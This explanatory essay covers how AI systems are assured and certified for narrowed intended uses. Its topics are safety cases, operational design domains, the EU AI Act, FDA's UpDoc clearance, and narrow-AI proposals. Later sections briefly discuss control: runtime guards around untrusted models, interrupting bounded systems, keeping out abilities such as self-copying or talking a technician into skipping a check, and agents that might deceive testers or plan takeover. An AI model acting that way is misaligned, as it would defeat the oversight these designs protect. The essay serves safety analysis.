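# Restricting Intended Use to Make AI Assurance Affordable

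## What a certified product claims, and for which conditions

Assurance means producing evidence and arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose, so that someone other than its maker can check them. Certification is formal approval of a product by an authority or accredited body, based on that evidence. Aircraft, medicines and railway signals reach the market this way, automated vehicles have begun to, and the European Union is extending the practice to AI.

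When an authority approves an aircraft or a drug, it finds the product safe enough for a purpose the maker has named, under conditions the maker has stated, not safe in general. The maker has a good deal of say over how much to claim, and claiming less leaves less to prove. AI developers could try the same approach, either by seeking approval for a few bounded uses or by building systems that can do only one kind of task. Regulators, engineers and AI safety researchers disagree about whether it would work.

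### The safety case

Engineers in many industries argue for a system's approval in a document called a safety case. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid) gives the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

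For example, a carmaker might want approval for a car that drives itself on motorways in clear weather. Under scope, the maker names the car, its sensors and software, and the roads, weather and speeds for which the argument holds. The objective sets how safe the car must be. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims, such as that the car keeps its lane, brakes in time for a queue, and detects that the motorway is ending. The evidence is the test drives, simulations and design analyses that support each claim. A reviewer starts by assuming the car is unsafe, and the maker has to persuade her otherwise.

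Restricting a product's intended use narrows the conditions its safety claim covers, but it doesn't relax the safety objective, which can be very strict. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train maker Alstom, report that the most critical railway functions must have fewer than one hazardous failure in 100 million hours of operation. One such function is the interlocking that stops signals from setting conflicting routes. They say that AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, which falls short, and that railways therefore keep AI out of safety-critical functions for now. The comparison is loose, because accuracy counts errors per input while the railway figure counts hazards per hour, and another safeguard may catch many of the errors. Still, a camera model that processes one frame a second and errs on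 one frame in a hundred makes 36 errors an hour, and restricting its intended use doesn't by itself close a gap that large.

Safety cases are a reaction to an older method, in which makers showed that they had followed design rules for the product. According to Buhl and colleagues, critics objected after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s that these rules gave makers little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways now approve a safety case before they grant a licence. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, though most practitioners think they do. Some critics think the method creates false confidence because adequate safety cases are so hard to write and review.

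### One device under several names

In every field that certifies products, the maker writes down the limits of what it claims. The general term for these limits is "intended use", which means the purpose, users and circumstances for which the maker offers a product and seeks approval.

An aircraft's type certificate, which approves its design, comes with operating limitations, such as maximum weights and speeds and the kinds of flight it may make. Many light aircraft, for example, may not fly into known icing. A drug or medical device has indications for use, which specify the condition it treats or diagnoses and the intended patients.

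For automated vehicles, the statement is the operational design domain (ODD), which sets out the operating conditions in which the maker has designed a system to work and shown that it does. The definition from the engineering society SAE, quoted by Ryan and McDermid, includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ASAM, a standards body for vehicle development, gives an example close to the motorway car: a four-lane divided motorway, in dry conditions only. A slow shuttle bus might instead have fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists on them. The choice of ODD determines which situations engineers have to test.

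ODDs have spread beyond cars. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe one for a model that detects weld defects in photographs. Domain experts set limits on image brightness and allowed rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and displacement of the part by up to 5 millimetres.

Article 3 of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines "intended purpose" as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the specific setting and conditions of use. That purpose is established by the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour. The intended purpose also determines whether a system counts as high-risk, which brings heavy duties of proof.

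Those duties apply from December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. By that update, the standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards that providers of high-risk systems are to follow, which covers quality management.

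The consequences of using a product outside its limits differ more than the names for those limits. A pilot who ignores an operating limitation breaks the law, but a doctor can usually prescribe a drug for an unlisted condition legally, and such off-label use is common. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) restate the AI Act's rule that a company that changes a system's purpose, and so makes it high-risk, may take on the provider's duties.

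### What the motorway claim leaves open

The motorway car has a real counterpart in vehicles covered by Regulation 157, a rule on automated lane keeping from UNECE, the United Nations' economic commission for Europe. Drivers can activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first version of the rule covered driving at up to 60 km/h in one lane, in effect a traffic-jam assistant. Regulators later widened the claim to include speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

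In June 2026 the same body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They require manufacturers to make a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Under the draft rules, the safety case would have to specify the ODD and show that the system has been sufficiently validated for its intended scope (Sidley, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers would also have to monitor vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and revise their account of the hazards as they learn more.

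A buyer of the motorway car learns from its approval only that a reviewer accepted the argument for dry motorways at the stated speeds. The car may perform very well or very badly in rain, and the maker may well have data on this, but the approval doesn't cover it. Limiting the claim to "clear weather" doesn't settle what happens when rain starts halfway through a journey at 120 km/h. A careful safety case has to deal with that moment, because the car can't avoid it, and with a pedestrian who climbs a fence onto a road that bans pedestrians. The argument therefore has to address some conditions that the maker excluded from the claim.

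The wording of the conditions is also a problem. "Clear weather" is a human category, and Ryan and McDermid, of the University of York, argue that a machine-learning component has its own operating domain, made of arrays of numbers, which may not match the one people wrote down. They show an image classifier that labelled a piece of street art as a bus. Fog and rain are hard for a driver but may not be hard for the model, which may fail in other conditions. If so, tests that follow only the human description will give false confidence. Ryan and McDermid would rather probe the trained model to find its actual limits and build safeguards around those, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

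I would expect the gap to vary with the kind of limit.

Software can directly measure the brightness and rotation of a weld photograph. It is harder to check whether the weather is clear, and harder still to check whether a legal question is routine.

### Why a general-purpose model fits badly

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many unrelated tasks. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are a familiar example. The European Commission based its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on levels of risk, before such models were widely known. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the models' popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. The final law has a separate chapter for them, and regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

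Engineers start a safety case with a list of hazards, which they draw from the product's intended use. For the motorway car, the list includes a lorry cutting in, a shed tyre, worn lane markings and a queue just over the brow of a hill. The list is long, but a team can work through it, and accident records will show some of what the team has missed. A language model is harder to assess because one customer may use it to summarise leases, another to suggest drug doses and another to write code for a pump controller. A wrong number is a nuisance in a lease but may kill someone in a drug dose. The provider didn't offer the model for any of these jobs in particular, and customers keep finding new uses, so the provider has no fixed list of hazards to start from. The closest equivalent in driving is a "level 5" vehicle, which can drive itself anywhere. Its ODD is unlimited, according to *Road Vehicles*,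 iTeh Standards' summary of the international standard on the subject.

If the law depends on a system's intended purpose, someone still has to state that purpose. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance said that providers could argue that they never designed their system for a given high-risk use, and that failing to prevent a use differs from intending it. Most of the responsibility would then move to the customer. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, sets out a similar argument that users define the purpose by choosing how to use the system. For example, if Microsoft's terms forbade using its Copilot assistant to screen job applications and a customer's employee did so anyway, the customer might become the provider of a high-risk system without knowing it.

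The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 largely contradict the providers' argument. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service doesn't help if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. The guidelines are only a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. If they stand, though, a provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk class will have to limit what it offers consistently, in its marketing as well as its terms.

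A safety case does not have to specify a single use. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most capable general-purpose systems will often be widely released and used by many people in open-ended ways. They therefore start from a harm instead of a list of uses. Their illustrative sketch argues that a model is not capable enough to cause catastrophe, and sets the limit at a yearly probability of one in ten million for an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Even a sound argument of this kind would not show whether the drug doses are right.

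### Three ways to narrow

A maker who wants less to prove can narrow the claim, the permitted use or the product's abilities:

- **Say less.** The maker shrinks the claim and leaves the product alone. The carmaker writes "motorways, clear weather" in its documents, and the car would still drive through a town in the rain if its owner switched the system on there.
- **Permit less.** The maker adds a use limit, which is any restriction meant to keep a product within its intended use, whether written, contractual or technical. The car checks its map and rain sensor, and the system will not engage elsewhere. For a language model, the provider may write an acceptable use policy, its terms on what customers may and may not do, or add a filter that blocks out-of-domain requests, those that fall outside the intended use.
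- **Be able to do less.** The maker builds a narrow model, one that lacks the ability to do tasks outside one domain, as distinct from one told not to do them. A driving model that has never learned to handle junctions would be narrow in this sense.

These categories overlap a little, since "do not use in rain" in a manual is both part of the claim and a written use limit. They differ in what happens when someone uses the product outside its stated conditions. If the maker has only narrowed the claim, the car still drives in the rain, but no reviewer has checked how well. A use limit also leaves the ability in place, so the maker has to show both that the limit holds and that the car is safe within it. A narrow model has no hidden ability to unlock, but it may still produce an output for inputs it wasn't built to handle. The weld model may well return a verdict on a part turned by 60 degrees,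 much as the image classifier returned "bus" for a painting. Narrow models can therefore need use limits too, to keep such inputs out.

European law already distinguishes between these measures in one case. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that generate realistic sexual imagery of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, explains that the ban covers systems that providers intend for this purpose. It also covers any system whose design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards, so a provider cannot avoid the ban just by claiming a narrow intended use. The law's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, which removes ability, and refusal training, output filters and usage restrictions, which limit use.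 William Fry thinks that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that it had done enough. The Commission's draft guidelines are less strict for high-risk uses. They seem to allow a provider to exclude a use in words, provided that the exclusion is clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

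## The case for assessing one use at a time

Safety engineers who favour bounded approvals would assess the lease summariser, the dose adviser and the program that writes pump code separately. They would treat the general-purpose model inside each as one component among several, and would not try to assess it on its own. A hospital needs an argument about the dose adviser, and a finding that the underlying model is safe in general would be of little use to it, even if someone could produce one.

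*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) sets out this position in detail. Heidy Khlaaf wrote it for the security firm Trail of Bits a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

### From a missing envelope to one assessment per use

Khlaaf starts with the meaning of "safety". AI researchers often use the word to mean alignment, or getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to. Khlaaf regards alignment as an ordinary system requirement, such as that a self-driving car move into the correct lane before a turn. Engineers use "safety" to mean the absence of harm to others, and a system can do harm while working exactly as its makers wanted. Her safety requirement for the same car is that it must not cross a lane line if this would force another road user, driving at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. An engineer can write that requirement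 only after learning that the product is a car and will share the road.

In her account, risk also depends on the setting. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines how severe the harm would be with how probable it is. An assessor who doesn't know whether the model is summarising leases or suggesting drug doses can't estimate either.

Khlaaf objects that most audits of algorithms measure general properties without stating an operational envelope, her term for the conditions that an ODD sets out. She argues that the number of possible applications of general models makes their risk and safety intractable to evaluate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later made a similar point in an August 2026 discussion paper, saying that medical devices using generative AI may have too large a range of inputs and outputs to test, according to the trade publication MedTech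 Dive. But the agency draws a different conclusion. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that it is considering a competency-based approach, a form of approval for general ability that has its own section below.

Khlaaf draws on aviation, where an authority certifies a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. There is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle across all domains, and engineers didn't wait for one before they certified airliners. She thinks it would be just as unproductive to assume that someone must first work out how to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task. In her view, developers should instead assess the risks of each intended use, even when the same risk appears in several uses, because its source and consequences may differ.

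The aviation analogy is imperfect because authorities also certify engines separately, and manufacturers fit the same engine to several aircraft. Aviation practice therefore doesn't rule out assessing a shared component. But an engine has one function, with stated limits on thrust and temperature, and an aircraft maker knows what the engine's certificate covers. A language model has no comparable rating that would carry over from work on leases to work on insulin.

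Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres reach a harsher conclusion in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), an essay on the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task. They argue that engineers can properly test a system by standard principles only if it has a specific application, and they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of pursuing AGI. Khlaaf accepts that companies will deploy general models, but asks them to define each use first.

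### Five categories, applied to a skin-cancer classifier

Khlaaf defines a use by borrowing the ODD from automated driving and replacing roads and weather with five categories that could apply to any AI system. One of her examples is a classifier that checks images of skin for cancer.

| Category | What the assessor considers | Entry for the skin-cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as law, finance or health | Human health |
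| Users and agents | Everyone who uses the system, builds it, labels its data or is subject to its output | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which the hazard arises, from training data to interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability or race along which harm may fall unequally | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, money, equipment and staff | Data |

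The assessor asks what could go wrong in each combination. In this one, the training images don't properly represent some groups of people. Someone then uses the classifier on non-white skin, and it misses a cancer or calls it benign. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, which means "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency. The team then adds safeguards and rates the hazard again, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains.

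A general accuracy score could easily hide this hazard. Suppose that 95 of 100 test images show light skin, and the classifier gets 90 per cent of those right but only half of the other five. Its overall accuracy is 88 per cent, and someone who saw only that score could mistake a classifier that fails a particular group of patients for one that is slightly less accurate for everyone.

Khlaaf's two other examples have little in common with the first. In an automated vehicle, a faulty calculation produces an error value instead of a number, the error carries through to the speed limit in the planning software, and the car accelerates out of control. In an advertising system, the victim is a worker who has to read hateful material about her own gender identity to label it as training data. An audit of the finished model would miss that harm, but Khlaaf identifies it because data labellers are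 on her list of people to consider.

Khlaaf's categories are looser than a driving system's operational design domain (ODD). A driver or a sensor can check a condition such as "dry, divided motorways only", but "human health" covers most of medicine, and race is not an operating condition at all. Khlaaf tells assessors to refine the categories for their own field, and they would need to do so before using them to limit a system's use. The maker of the skin classifier, for example, would need to specify which skin tones, kinds of lesion and cameras it covers, and who may take the picture. As it stands, the taxonomy is more useful for asking who might be harmed than for setting limits on use.

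The other difficulty is estimating how often an AI system will fail. Khlaaf concedes that this is an open problem, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Nobody has yet found a good way to check the judgement that a hazard is "probable" in 2B. Engineers who assess one use can therefore finish a list of its hazards without knowing how likely each one is.

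### Guards around a component nobody trusts

When an AI system's failure rate is unknown, engineers can design the larger system around it so that its failures matter less. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) develop this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They note that critical systems typically need to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish such a low rate, so engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, called guards, that check its behaviour while it runs. Engineers can build some of these guards by conventional methods and assure them to a high standard.

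A guard can recognise an error only if someone has specified what counts as one, and a bounded use helps most with that specification. A guard on an insulin calculator can reject any dose above a maximum that the physician has set, but no one could set such a limit in advance for most of what a general chatbot produces. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely mainly on guards for AI systems with specific functions. For general-purpose AI, they lean more on resilience, meaning the ability to recover after something has gone wrong. They think resilience suits new technologies when some failures are acceptable, but can't be the direct answer when the harm is irreversible.

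When a model has a bounded use, an engineer can put a simple, well-understood check between the model and the patient. I think this is a better argument for assessing one use at a time than the intractability of testing a general model, because it would hold even if someone found an affordable way to do that testing.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli call the assessment of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. They contrast it with "upstream" work on what a model could do in any setting, such as explaining how to make a bomb, and suggest that each field could draw on the other.

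Examining the context also reveals hazards outside the software. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many failures of complex systems to engineers who drew the system boundary too narrowly, leaving out the organisation and the people around the machine. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied a hazard analysis method to a prescription-monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. So even when a maker narrows a product's purpose, the assessment still has to include everyone the product affects.

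### What FDA cleared in UpDoc

UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, illustrates a bounded claim for a product that includes a conversational system. A physician or other trained healthcare provider enters a treatment plan through a web portal, including the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then types, chats or speaks to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and the app returns the next insulin instruction.

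FDA cleared the product on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281, less than three months after receiving the application. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits the product to prescription use in adults with type 2 diabetes and rules out use by patients with type 1 diabetes. The product may give insulin instructions based on a plan that a healthcare provider has specified.

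The cloud software has two parts, a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. Judging by the names, one probably talks to the patient and the other works out the dose, but FDA states only that the cloud application computes the instructions from the provider's settings. FDA lets the company add insulin products, screen layouts and ways of entering data without applying to FDA again, provided that every change keeps "deterministic insulin dosing logic". With deterministic logic, the same inputs always give the same dose, so engineers can test it in the ordinary way.

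The company describes further limits in a summary that FDA (2025) released with the clearance letter. The app bases its instructions only on the provider's protocol. Unless the provider specifies otherwise, a single adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20 per cent. The provider sets the interval between increases, which may be 3 to 10 days depending on the insulin. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention. It does not diagnose the symptom.

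The evidence was correspondingly modest. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, here an insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. The company submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests and did no clinical testing for the application. FDA accepted that patients with varying experience of technology could carry out the critical tasks safely. It classes the product as a drug-dose calculator, under a regulation originally about lung-function calculations. The company did not have to show that the conversational agent gives good medical advice, because giving medical advice is not part of the claim.

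### Whether this counts as clearing a language model

UpDoc announced the clearance on 25 June 2026. In its press release, UpDoc (2026) called the product the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. The public FDA documents on K253281 don't mention a language model.

Other official statements make the claim harder to accept. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), published two weeks before the announcement, found that FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. It may have missed the UpDoc clearance, which was six months old but which the company had not yet publicised. A statement from the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, is harder to explain. After the discussion paper came out in August, a spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised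 more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet that used generative AI.

Despite the title of *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, acknowledges that the press release may refer to a newer version with its own clearance. Assuming the release refers to K253281, Innolitics infers from UpDoc's patents that a language model turns conversation into structured facts, such as a glucose value or a missed dose, and that a fixed algorithm then determines the insulin dose. This fits the FDA documents, but the patents don't prove that UpDoc built the device this way.

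If that reading is right, both statements could be true in a sense. The product would contain a language model, but FDA might not count it as a generative AI device because the model only collects data. Alternatively, the model may have been added later, or the department's spokesperson may have been wrong. Until FDA clears this up, UpDoc is good evidence that a regulator will approve a tightly bounded insulin calculator with a conversational front end, but it does little to show that a regulator has judged a language model safe for medical use.

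UpDoc says its platform also facilitates lab orders and coordinates with care teams, but the cleared indications include neither function. Some of this may not need clearance, since the Congressional Research Service notes that US law excludes certain administrative and record-keeping software from the definition of a medical device. A hospital that buys an "FDA-cleared platform" would still need to ask which parts FDA reviewed.

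A pilot in Utah draws its boundary elsewhere. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the state waived its rule that a licensed professional must write prescriptions, so that Nolla Health's AI system could prescribe eight topical acne medicines. The system examines the patient's face, scores the acne and chooses the treatment itself. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, then reviews those for the next 400 patients weekly, after they go out. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent each month.

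In UpDoc, the provider's protocol limits what the software may decide. In Utah, the AI makes the medical decision, but the likely damage from a wrong decision is limited because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The state is also gathering evidence from patients in the approved use, which a general test of medical knowledge wouldn't supply. Both are approvals for a single use, but the Utah method would be a bad first approach for insulin.

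### The abilities that remain inside the device

If UpDoc does contain a general language model, that model can still discuss chest pain, pregnancy or a relative's blood-pressure tablets. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, found that two popular models readily gave the kind of decision support that would normally make software a medical device, although FDA had authorised neither for that purpose. Those models are now old, but the finding shows that a developer who wants a conversational form for recording glucose may end up with a system that also gives unauthorised medical advice.

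ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires a maker to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. For a glucose meter, the list of such misuses is manageable. But a patient who talks to a medical app every morning will foreseeably ask it about a new rash or whether she can stop another drug, so the maker has to consider how the app will respond to questions from any area of medicine. The maker therefore still faces the open-ended list of hazards that narrowing the intended use was supposed to remove.

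UpDoc's lock deals with some of this, because it stops the dosing when a patient reports an unexpected symptom, but it is unclear whether it also limits what the agent says in reply to a question. A stricter design would let the model only fill in fields, and have ordinary software choose every reply from wording approved in advance. The model would keep its other abilities, but they could not affect the patient. Innolitics recommends something close to the first half of this design, with structured fields, checks and confirmations between the model and the clinical logic. The conversation would be stiffer, and a developer who goes far enough in this direction may have little reason to pay for a general model. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether instructions and filters can keep a less restricted model within its domain.

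Even a model that never leaves its domain can do harm by recording the wrong fact. Innolitics considers this the main risk of such a design, greater than the risk that the model invents a dose. Suppose that a patient takes 20 units of insulin and the agent keeps recording her glucose as higher than it is. Even with the dosing logic working correctly, the first increase under the default limit could take her to 24 units, and three in a row to nearly 35, unless the physician's maximum stops the rise sooner.

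Bloomfield and Rushby point out the same problem in self-driving cars, where it is difficult to build a guard that doesn't itself depend on AI to see other vehicles. One remedy is a second, different source of information. UpDoc has one for glucose, since the app can take readings directly from a Bluetooth meter or continuous monitor, but for symptoms it has only the patient's account.

### Conditions that matter to the model

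A written ODD can also leave out the conditions that make a model fail. Ryan and McDermid's street-art "bus" showed that people and models can categorize things differently, and Khlaaf's method is exposed to the same problem. Her assessor finds the hazard for patients with dark skin because race is on the list. If the classifier had instead learned to associate cancer with a ruler that dermatologists lay beside suspicious moles, "training data" would be the right heading to look under, but none of the five headings would lead an assessor straight to the ruler.

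Language is a more practical example. FDA lets UpDoc add support for languages such as Spanish and Mandarin to patient instructions and the app's interface without a new application. The agency classes this as a user-interface improvement, along with changes to colours and icons. That is reasonable for a dose calculator, because 24 units is the same dose in any language. But if the change also covered conversations with the agent, the language model would have to handle different speech, idioms for being unwell and ways of saying numbers. Its errors might then change a good deal, even though the intended use would still read "adults with type 2 diabetes".

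The plan requires the company to test each change and assess its effect on users, so the company could notice this. But an engineer would have to realise that the language affects the component that recognises speech, even though it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Supporters of one-use assessment can reply that the problem is worse for evaluators of general models, who also have to guess which conditions affect the model and have far more of them to consider. With one use, a team can collect data from the actual clinic, look for patterns in the failures, and then tighten the ODD. Bloomfield and Rushby also include "micro-ODDs" among their ways to reduce the trust placed in AI perception. The reply is fair, but every new condition needs testing, and the cost of covering them all may reduce the savings from the narrow claim.

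## The case for building systems that can do only one kind of task

If the language model in a diabetes app has learned nothing about skin, the maker doesn't have to prove that a filter will stop it from giving advice on rashes. Some researchers would therefore limit what an AI system can do, whereas Khlaaf would leave its abilities unchanged and assess each use.

Proponents expect single-task systems to make assurance evidence easier to produce. The maker doesn't have to prevent careless or determined users from using the system for other tasks, because it can't do them. There are also fewer hazards to consider, since a weld-inspection system that can't discuss law can't give bad legal advice. In a small enough domain, engineers may be able to define a correct output precisely enough to prove that the system will produce one, or to prove a limit on how often it will fail.

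The maker still has to show that the system lacks the ability, which is hard for a model trained on general text. The proposals also differ in what they limit, and a system with narrow tasks or few powers to act may still have very general knowledge.

### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. One of the services would develop new ones. He argued for this model over the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Together the services could do whatever a general agent could do, so he saw no compelling practical reason to build the agent.

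Drexler limits each system's task and the time and resources it may spend, but not necessarily its knowledge. He thinks a translation service could benefit from deep knowledge of philosophy, chemistry and engineering, and would still be safe because each job ends when it delivers the text. He expects developers who optimise for quality and cost to remove everything that doesn't help with the task, including any spare time in which a component could plan to take over the world.

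Drexler's evidence is ordinary product testing. Developers can test a stable, single-purpose product extensively before release, and can reuse a well-tested vision or planning component elsewhere. Testing a component separately is also more informative than testing the same function inside an agent, which might have wider goals and a reason to deceive the testers. Drexler adds that even when a model is opaque, developers can tell roughly what it can't do by knowing what went into it. In his view, abilities far from its task will be "reliably absent", so a translation system will not be able to steer vehicles.

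That last claim has not held up well for language models. The well-read translator in Drexler's example would have to learn from huge amounts of general text, and models trained on such text turned out to be able to write code and give medical advice as well. Developers now commonly adapt one general model to many services. Each service may look like one of Drexler's, with a bounded, testable task, but the underlying model still has its other abilities.

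### Forbidden abilities

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 LessWrong post that Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes limiting the abilities themselves. Mateusz defines a Bounded AI as one that can have effects large enough to deliver the benefits of superintelligence, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints that prevent great damage.

To show that a system is bounded, a developer would state how large its effects could be inside and outside its domain, and how easily people could interrupt them. The system qualifies only if this statement is enough to infer that deploying it won't cause unacceptable damage, by which Mateusz mainly means catastrophe. This is close to a safety case. He sets stricter limits on effects outside the domain, where people have less control, and wants more assurance that people can interrupt the system when they are less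 sure of its limits. The developer also has to understand the domain well, which Mateusz thinks rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, though perhaps not subtasks that people can check.

One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells or organoids, which are miniature organs grown from cells. It needs to read the literature, design experiments and run them. It must not be good at modelling human psychology or know enough computer engineering to copy itself to another machine. A person or a non-AI system checks every experiment before it runs. If the assistant lacks the forbidden abilities, its developer needs much less evidence to show that it couldn't talk a technician into skipping that check.

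The example of an agent that writes software is less convincing. The agent must be unable to introduce backdoors deliberately, but a programmer who knows how to keep vulnerabilities out of a program generally knows how to put them in. Mateusz recognises the general problem, calling a domain high-risk when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. His examples include self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy. Forbidding abilities may therefore work worst in some of the fields where people most want assurance.

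He offers AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that useful bounded systems exist. That is an easy case, because predicting a protein's shape doesn't require persuasion or planning. He calls it a conjecture that some combination of abilities is both safe and useful enough for more demanding work. He took some encouragement from the uneven abilities of models such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. He didn't know how long such gaps would last, and those models are now old.

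### Training on one subject

A more direct way to keep an ability out of a model is never to train the model on it. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho et al., 2026) proposes language models that learn from only one domain. The word "monotropic" comes from a theory of autism in which attention concentrates on a few interests.

The definition has four conditions. The developer deliberately restricts training to a well-defined domain. The developer accepts poor performance outside that domain to improve performance within it. The training data come from validated physical, mathematical or logical models. The trained system behaves predictably and verifiably inside the domain and is explicitly incompetent outside it.

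Leitão Filho and colleagues built a small single-task model, Mini-Enedina, which analyses the bending, stress and fatigue of power transmission shafts. It has 37.5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while large language models typically have tens of billions or more. They trained it on 60,000 problems that numerical software generated, solved and checked. They argue that this training data makes the model easier to audit, because a reviewer can trace each example to a validated calculation. The model's answers also include computer code, which the reviewer can run independently.

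Their safety argument uses a standard formula for expected harm:

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \sum_d P(q \in d)\,\epsilon_d\,H_d$$

For each domain $d$, the formula multiplies the probability that a question falls in that domain by the model's error rate there and the harm an error would do. Suppose that 95 per cent of questions are about shafts and the model gets 1 per cent of them wrong, while the other 5 per cent are about something else and it gets 20 per cent of those wrong. If every error is equally harmful, the questions that aren't about shafts account for just over half of the expected harm. A model that refused them all would remove that half, and its maker would need evidence only about shafts.

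When Leitão Filho and colleagues asked Mini-Enedina about history, literature and general physics, it produced repetitive, incoherent text instead of refusing. They concede that this isn't a graceful failure but point out that a user would notice it immediately.

An engineer is far more likely to ask the model about a flat plate, or a shaft made of a material that doesn't stretch in proportion to the load, than about a novel. Both engineering questions are outside the model's domain, but the answer might look just like a normal shaft analysis. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that domains have fuzzy boundaries and that detecting when a question falls outside them is an open engineering problem. Until someone solves it, the maker still needs evidence about how the model handles questions just outside its domain.

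It is also unclear how much the language model adds here. A company with the validated software could run it directly, and might need a model only to turn an engineer's description into inputs. A later section discusses whether narrow models perform well enough to be worth having.

### Proof for a stated application

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a more ambitious attempt to reduce the burden of evidence. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme sought mathematical guarantees for AI in specific applications. The programme grew out of David "davidad" Dalrymple's work on "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that Mateusz considers related to Bounded AI.

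For an AI controller that balances an electricity grid, engineers would first write a world model, which describes mathematically how the grid responds to the controller, and a specification of acceptable effects, such as keeping the grid's frequency within set limits. A verifier would then produce an auditable proof certificate showing that the controller meets the specification in the world model.

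This approach limits which outputs may take effect. An untrusted general model could design the controller, because the proof covers only the finished controller. A reviewer could then check a certificate instead of doing an impossible amount of testing. This would help most with functions like railway interlocking, where the permitted failure rate is extremely low.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on a proof by Bengio and colleagues, observes that formal safety arguments for capable AI tend to depend on some boundary, and that the hard part is enforcing it without assuming what the proof was meant to establish. The grid engineers would need independent reasons to think that the model included every important kind of fault.

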